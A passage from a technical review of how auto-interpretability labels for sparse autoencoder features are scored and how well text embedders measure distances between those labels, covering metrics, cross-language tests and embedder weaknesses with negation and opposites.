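- **Responsiveness** uses natural text only. A language model rates how clearly each passage contains the labelled concept, and the measure checks whether passages that contain it activate the feature more.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations all come from passages with the concept. A feature with a second, unlabelled meaning scores low.
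- **Faithfulness** checks whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $a_c$ is the activation on a passage with the concept and $a_n$ the activation on one without it, the score is

$$\big|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

which is 0 if the concept makes no difference and 1 if it separates the passages perfectly.

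A feature that fires on the phrase "under someone's belt" had the label "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activated it contained the word, but clarity was low because a writer given only the label would write about ordinary belts. This pattern is a warning sign that the label has the right topic but is too general to identify the feature. *FADE* reports a cluster of SAE features with this pattern. Another label was so broad that responsiveness and purity were low as well, presumably because it fitted many passages that did not activate the feature.

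The main results come from 1,000 random features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares Neuronpedia's labels with new ones the researchers wrote, for a smaller and a larger SAE.

| Labels | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| New | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
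| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The new labels have an advantage because the researchers used *FADE* to improve the prompts that generated them. The effect of SAE size doesn't depend on this advantage. Clarity was 0.11 and 0.14 lower in the larger SAE, while responsiveness and purity were only 0.03 to 0.07 lower. The researchers suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to describe.

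Paulo and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma 2 9B, where labels for the larger SAE had higher detection and fuzzing scores. The models and methods differ, but the choice of negative examples may explain some of the conflict. Rarer, more specialised features are easier to tell from random text, so a larger SAE can score higher even if its labels are worse at separating neighbouring features. If so, ordinary label scores are least informative for large SAEs, which have the most near neighbours to distinguish by label distance.

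Labels that scored high on one measure did not always score high on the others. Among labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the full set, and their purity was worse.

*FADE* doesn't test neighbours directly either. To measure clarity, it uses random natural passages as negatives, and it discards passages that only partly express the concept. A specific label would differ most from a vague one on these borderline passages, but they are hard to rate. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, agreed with GPT-4o on only 44.8% of them.

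### The same meaning in other languages and scripts

A label can name the right concept but overstate how widely the feature responds to it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting text from one alphabet to the other changes every letter but not the words or their meaning.

Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's educational texts and travel guides, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each English sentence and translated it into the other languages. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected the bad ones, which made up 4% of the English set and 29% of the Serbian.

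He ran every version through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. For each sentence, he kept the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than language or form. Going by its label, each of these features should also fire on the other versions, and the table shows how often it didn't.

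| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Serbian sentences about four times as often as on the English paraphrases. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

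The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how Karne selected the features. He chose ones that fire on English and Russian versions of the same sentence, which favored those languages, so he treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because he used neither to select features. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 1.48.

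The results may also depend on checking only the last token, since a feature that fired earlier in the sentence but not there counts as a miss. The tokeniser may matter too, because it splits Cyrillic Serbian into about 15% more tokens than Latin Serbian, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two scripts shared.

The study tests features more than it tests labels. Results were nearly the same whether the labels came from Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite, and removing the filter for content labels also made little difference. A label that read "Olympic athletes, mainly in English" would not have changed the miss rates. The study does establish that ordinary labels omit this language limit.

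If a label omits something about a feature, label distance omits it too. Suppose two features both have the label "political leaders", but one fires in every language and the other mostly in English. Their label distance is 0. That may be close enough for searching English text, but someone who wants to detect a topic in Serbian would need to know which of the two features to use. *FADE* warns of a related bias, in which a language model describing a feature names the concept's language only if it isn't English.

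### Judging features without labels

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that a label's score mixes how coherent the feature is with how well the labeler described it. The score also depends on the prompt, the number of snippets and the format of the label, and the usual approach assumes that a feature's meaning fits into a short phrase. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell activating text from other text, with or without a description.

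In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees four text snippets that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 features of a small model, SmolLM2, the researchers themselves were right 64% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

The results are less damaging to labels than the argument suggests. Across those features, human accuracy at finding the intruder correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores, which depend on labels, and at 0.75 with the results of a language model doing the same task without labels. It correlated at only 0.48 with detection scores. Fuzzing therefore recovers much of what the label-free test measures, at least in ranking features from coherent to incoherent.

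Intruder detection has the same weakness as ordinary detection. The intruder comes from text that activates some other feature, usually an unrelated one. For the "stop" feature, four snippets would contain "stop" and the fifth wouldn't, so anyone could find the intruder without noticing "don't" or "won't". If the intruders came from text that activates the feature's closest neighbours, the task would test specificity and still need no labels.

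Even with a perfect label-free test, people would still need labels, because they search for features by typing words and can read a hundred labels in the time it takes to study the snippets of a few features. Paulo and Belrose's argument is more about what should count as evidence that two features are alike. Labels are good for finding candidate pairs among millions of features, but snippets are better for deciding whether the two features in a pair are alike.

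### What a good label score supports

Keeping only labels with detection scores above 0.9 before computing distances should remove many wrong labels, including the one about prepositions for the food feature. But it would keep "the word 'stop'" and discard "'stop' after 'don't'", as the earlier table shows. With random negatives, the filter could increase the share of vague labels in the collection.

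High label scores support a large distance between two features better than a small one. If one label is about cooking, another is about court rulings and both predict their features well, the two features mostly fire on different text. This inference is weaker when one passage can fit both labels, as with "recipes" and "verbs that give instructions". But if two features share the label "the word 'stop'", both labels can score close to 1 whether the features are duplicates or respond to entirely different uses of the word. SFAL does take other features into account, by comparing a feature's label neighbours with its co-active neighbours, but it can also give a high score to a label that only gets the topic right.

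McCann's test suggests a direct check for two features whose labels have close embeddings. A researcher can collect snippets on which exactly one of the features fires, show a language model both labels, and ask which label each snippet belongs to. If the model is usually right, the labels separate the features. If it does no better than guessing, either the labels are too vague for this pair or there is no clear boundary between the features. If such snippets are hard to find, the two features fire on nearly the same text, which is much better evidence of a duplicate than two high label scores.

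## Tests of the text embedder

Even when two labels describe their features exactly, comparing them depends on a text embedder, whose training determines which texts count as similar. For example, "the word 'not' before a verb" and "verbs that are not negated" describe opposite conditions, but they share a topic and two of their main words, so an embedder may well place them close together. Nobody seems to have measured this pair, but several studies have tested embedders on sentences that differ in the same kinds of ways.

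### How embedders learn similarity

A text embedder is usually a general language model trained further on pairs of texts that count as similar. Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Description-Based Text Similarity* that these pairs come from sources as varied as Reddit comments and logic exercises. The pairs mix several kinds of similarity, and no one explicitly defines the combined notion.

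A common training loss is InfoNCE. For a text $x$, its partner $p$ and a set of other texts $n$, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s(x,n)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a given gap in similarity matters. The loss falls as $x$ gets closer to its partner than to the other texts, which are often just whatever else is in the training batch.

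Suppose $x$ is "The horse is white", its partner is "The horse has a white coat", and the other texts are about tax law and football. The topic alone identifies the partner, so training on this batch does little to make the embedder represent the word "not" strongly. Detection scoring has the same weakness when its negative examples are random. Some developers add harder negatives, which should help.

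Opposites are a problem even before this stage, because language models learn words from their contexts, and "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes embedders' insensitivity to negation and antonyms to these shared contexts.

Human similarity ratings also favour texts on the same topic. Cao (2025) explains in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that a standard rating scale gives 0 to texts on different topics and 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. On that scale, a sentence and its negation could reasonably score 0.6.

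### Negation and opposites

Cao tested how embedders handle negation by taking sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and adding a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. When the two original sentences were near-paraphrases, embedders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in about 23% of cases. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one embedder gave a paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

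In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedders on more kinds of edit. They automatically changed one aspect of a sentence's meaning, then counted an error whenever the edited sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase. The table adds invented label pairs with similar differences. The error rates are for sentences, and nobody has measured them for these labels.

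| Edit | Errors | Invented labels with a similar difference |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | 31% | opening brackets / closing brackets |
| Negation | 29% | the word "not" before a verb / verbs that are not negated |
| Swapped roles | 21% | nouns that follow verbs / verbs that follow nouns |
| Missing detail | 10% | "stop" after "don't" / the word "stop" |
| More general word | 9% | the Dart language / programming languages |

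The last row probably understates how much trouble embedders have with vague labels. Li, Michail and colleagues kept only edits that an automatic check classed as contradictions with over 90% confidence. Replacing a word with a more general one rarely produces a contradiction, so the check would have removed most such edits. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) used a filter that didn't require contradiction, and found that more general words were about as hard for embedders as opposites and swapped roles.

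The errors in *Sentence Smith* also depend on how many words a paraphrase shares with the original. An edited sentence keeps most of the original's words, while a paraphrase may replace them. The small embedder all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.92 out of 1 on a dataset whose paraphrases shared most of their words with the originals, but 0.56 on one with more varied paraphrases.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, varied wording and meaning separately. Each of 20 original texts had variants with the same or opposite meaning, in close or distant wording. The test measured the chance that a random pair with the same meaning would score higher than a random pair with opposite meanings, so guessing would give 0.5.

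When the reversals had close wording and the faithful rewrites had distant wording, the result was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of embedder set-up and task, meaning that every reversal scored above every faithful rewrite. With wording held equal, the results ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. When complete reversals were compared directly with closely worded paraphrases, the two best embedders reached 0.79 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each task had only ten pairs of each kind, but the choice of embedder clearly matters.

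*ALEE* gives further evidence that embedders do represent negation. It tested whether an embedder placed a translated sentence closer to its English original than to an edited version of the original. Neither English sentence had much more wording in common with the translation than the other, and negation was the easiest of the four edits to detect. In *Sentence Smith*, where the edited sentence had an advantage in shared wording, negation was among the hardest. This difference in shared wording plausibly explains the conflict, though the embedders also differ between the studies.

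Labels are likely to have the same problem. The distance between labels could be too small when one labeler describes two opposite features in nearly identical words, and too large when two labelers describe the same feature in quite different words. A version of Frias's test with a few hundred real labels would show how often this happens and wouldn't require running the network or its SAE.

### Word order and short texts

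Word order affects embeddings. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that shuffling all the words in a text gave an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the original's for the language model T5 and 0.72 for BERT. Shuffling blocks of eight words, which keeps most phrases intact, gave similarities of 0.91 and 0.89.

*ReverseEOL* (2026) found a similar effect in embeddings from larger language models. It measured similarity with CKA, which is 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the same texts in the same way. Reversing or shuffling the words reduced CKA to between 0.67 and 0.71, but it stayed above 0.90 when only the prompt changed.

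Neither result guarantees that an embedder will distinguish "nouns that follow verbs" from "verbs that follow nouns". Shuffled text is mostly nonsense, whereas both labels are grammatical and about the same subject. The models in these two tests also had no special training for text similarity. The 21% error rate for swapped roles is more relevant, and suggests that embedders usually capture such differences but often miss them.

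An advantage of short labels is that a single changed word makes up more of the text. In *ALEE*, each edit changed only one sentence, and accuracy fell by about 15% to 16% from single sentences to paragraphs. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which negating a sentence of more than 40 words gave a similarity of 0.98 to the original, while changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave 0.96. Small differences that would be visible in short labels may therefore be harder to detect in a verbaliser's paragraph-length explanations.

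One of *ALEE*'s collections has a median length of 15 tokens, which is about the length of a label, but its texts are sentences and labels are often fragments. The closest evidence on fragments comes from *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which added "not" to the names of concepts. This moved the vector by 31% of its length. If both vectors have length one, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{0.31^2}{2} = 0.95$$

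so the label distance between a concept and its negation would be only 0.05. The shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, so the vectors do contain a consistent signal for negation. It is just small compared with the rest of the vector. The embedder in this test was the text half of a model trained to match images with captions, and one trained on pairs of texts may behave differently.

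### Is the cosine arbitrary?

A more fundamental objection is that the cosine between learned vectors may be meaningless. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) makes this argument about recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and use the dot product of the two to predict whether the user will choose the item.

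Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Tripling the first entry of each item and dividing the user's first entry by three changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.8. Dividing the items' first entries by three and tripling the user's instead would make it −0.8.

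In general, if the matrix $A$ produces the user vectors and $B$ holds the item vectors, any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal gives

$$(AD)(D^{-1}B^\top) = AB^\top$$

If training depends only on the product, every choice of $D$ gives the same training loss, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. In an extreme case, the cosine between any two different items is 0.

The proof assumes that the model is linear and that the penalty that keeps its numbers small applies only to the product of the two matrices. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't prove this.

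The argument is weak for most modern text embedders because their training loss uses the cosine itself. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that training on vectors of length one removes the freedom to stretch them, because stretching would change their length. The proof misses some special cases, such as the two items above, which can be scaled to length one and then stretched in a way that changes their cosine but not their lengths. But with thousands of text vectors pointing in varied directions, practically no uneven stretching would preserve every length. Many embedders also use the same network for both texts in a pair, so they can't stretch one text's vector and shrink the other's to compensate.

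Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help if the training loss left the cosines undetermined. The objection could therefore still apply to text embeddings made by averaging the activations of an ordinary language model.

Bouhsine also claims that the cosines of embedders trained this way reflect genuine relationships in meaning. This doesn't follow, because training can determine the cosines completely and still give opposites a high cosine if the training pairs rarely require the embedder to separate them.

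Even where cosines are well defined, another measure might rank texts better. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models. For ten of the models, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in rank correlation with the correct answers. For the other nine, whose vectors vary mostly along a few directions, the average gain was 0.055. A measure that uses only the rank order of each vector's entries did almost as well as the best alternative.

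Nearly all the models trained for text similarity were in the first group, so cosine is a sensible default for labels. E5-Mistral was an exception. Parupudi's diagnostic is easy to compute, and cosine becomes doubtful when one entry of the vector accounts for more than 1% of the total variance.

### Why cosines from two embedders are not comparable

The training loss only loosely constrains the overall level of the cosine similarities. Adding the same amount to every similarity in the InfoNCE formula multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. A low temperature also reduces the need to push unrelated texts far apart. At a temperature of 0.01, a partner whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another text's gets about 22,000 times as much weight in the formula.

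Tacheny (2026) tested six embedders in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* Their rank correlations with human ratings were similar, from 0.81 to 0.86. But the average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 was 0.76 for one embedder and 0.19 for another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base.

Jiang and colleagues filtered out pairs whose label similarity was 0.2 or higher, but this cutoff makes sense only for their embedder. Cao found that the E5 family gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to sentence pairs that people had rated at most 0.2. With an E5 embedder, the same cutoff would probably discard every pair.

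Van der Ben and colleagues also used a small E5 embedder, so the higher of the two baselines assumed for their relabelling results, 0.80, is quite plausible.

One safer approach is to measure how unusual a similarity is for the particular embedder and set of labels. Draw many random pairs of labels and compute

$$P(j,k) = \text{share of random pairs with similarity below } s_{\text{label}}(j,k)$$

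A similarity of 0.85 from one embedder might be higher than the scores of only 60% of random pairs, while 0.45 from another might be higher than 99%. The second score would then be much better evidence that two features are related.

Even with ranks or percentiles, embedders aren't interchangeable. In Tacheny's test, two embedders ranked two pairs by similarity in opposite orders in 8% to 15% of comparisons. A neighbour that ranks near the top with several embedders is a safer candidate than one that does so with only one.

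Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate each embedder by fitting an increasing function that maps its cosine similarities to human ratings. Before calibration, 29% to 73% of the pairs above a cut-off of 0.8 were similar according to those ratings, depending on the embedder; after calibration, 79% to 86% were. The calibrated values shifted on datasets with different rating instructions, so a function fitted to ordinary sentences may not suit labels. Calibrating label distance properly would require human ratings of label pairs.

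### Embedders for a chosen kind of similarity

Some embedders take an instruction with the text. For labels, the instruction might be to represent the pattern that activates a feature and ignore its general subject. It is unclear how well embedders follow such instructions. Instructor, an early embedder of this kind, ranked only ninth of 29 in *Sentence Smith*. An instruction-tuned version of E5 was at or near the top in *ALEE*, but this may be due to other parts of its training. In the SFAL study, an instruction helped with only one of the two models.

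Developers can also train an embedder on the distinctions it misses. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* does this with examples of negation written by a language model. Such training may weaken the embedder's other abilities, as the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) suggests. Cao instead leaves the embedder unchanged and gives more weight to the vector entries that best separate paraphrases from negations. One could then compute two distances from the same label embeddings, one with the new weights and one with the original weights for tasks where topic matters more.

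Ravfogel and colleagues trained an embedder for a different kind of similarity, matching abstract descriptions with sentences that fit them. This is close to the relation between a label and its snippets. GPT-3 wrote five valid and five misleading descriptions for each of about 166,000 Wikipedia sentences. For a sentence about dopamine, a valid description mentioned a neurotransmitter found in the brain, and a misleading one put it in the stomach. The misleading descriptions share the sentence's topic, so the embedder has to learn finer distinctions.

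The researchers then used 201 descriptions to search 9.55 million other sentences. Crowd workers judged that an average of 3.89 of the top five results fitted the description, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the rival embedders, which included Instructor. The new embedder still missed some details. For example, a search for the debut novel of a French author returned French novels that were not debuts.

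This embedder compares descriptions with texts, so it doesn't directly solve the problem of comparing two labels. Its training pulls all valid descriptions of a sentence towards that sentence, even if one is about a battle and another about a lost letter, so two labels could end up close if the same passage fits both. It would be more natural to compare one feature's label with the other feature's snippets, which would also make the result less dependent on how the second label is worded.

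Wikipedia descriptions probably contain few patterns like "'stop' after 'don't'", so an embedder for comparing features would need training on features. Training could pair each label with snippets that activate its feature, using snippets that activate only a near neighbour as negatives. The labels would have to be accurate, or the embedder would learn the labeler's mistakes.
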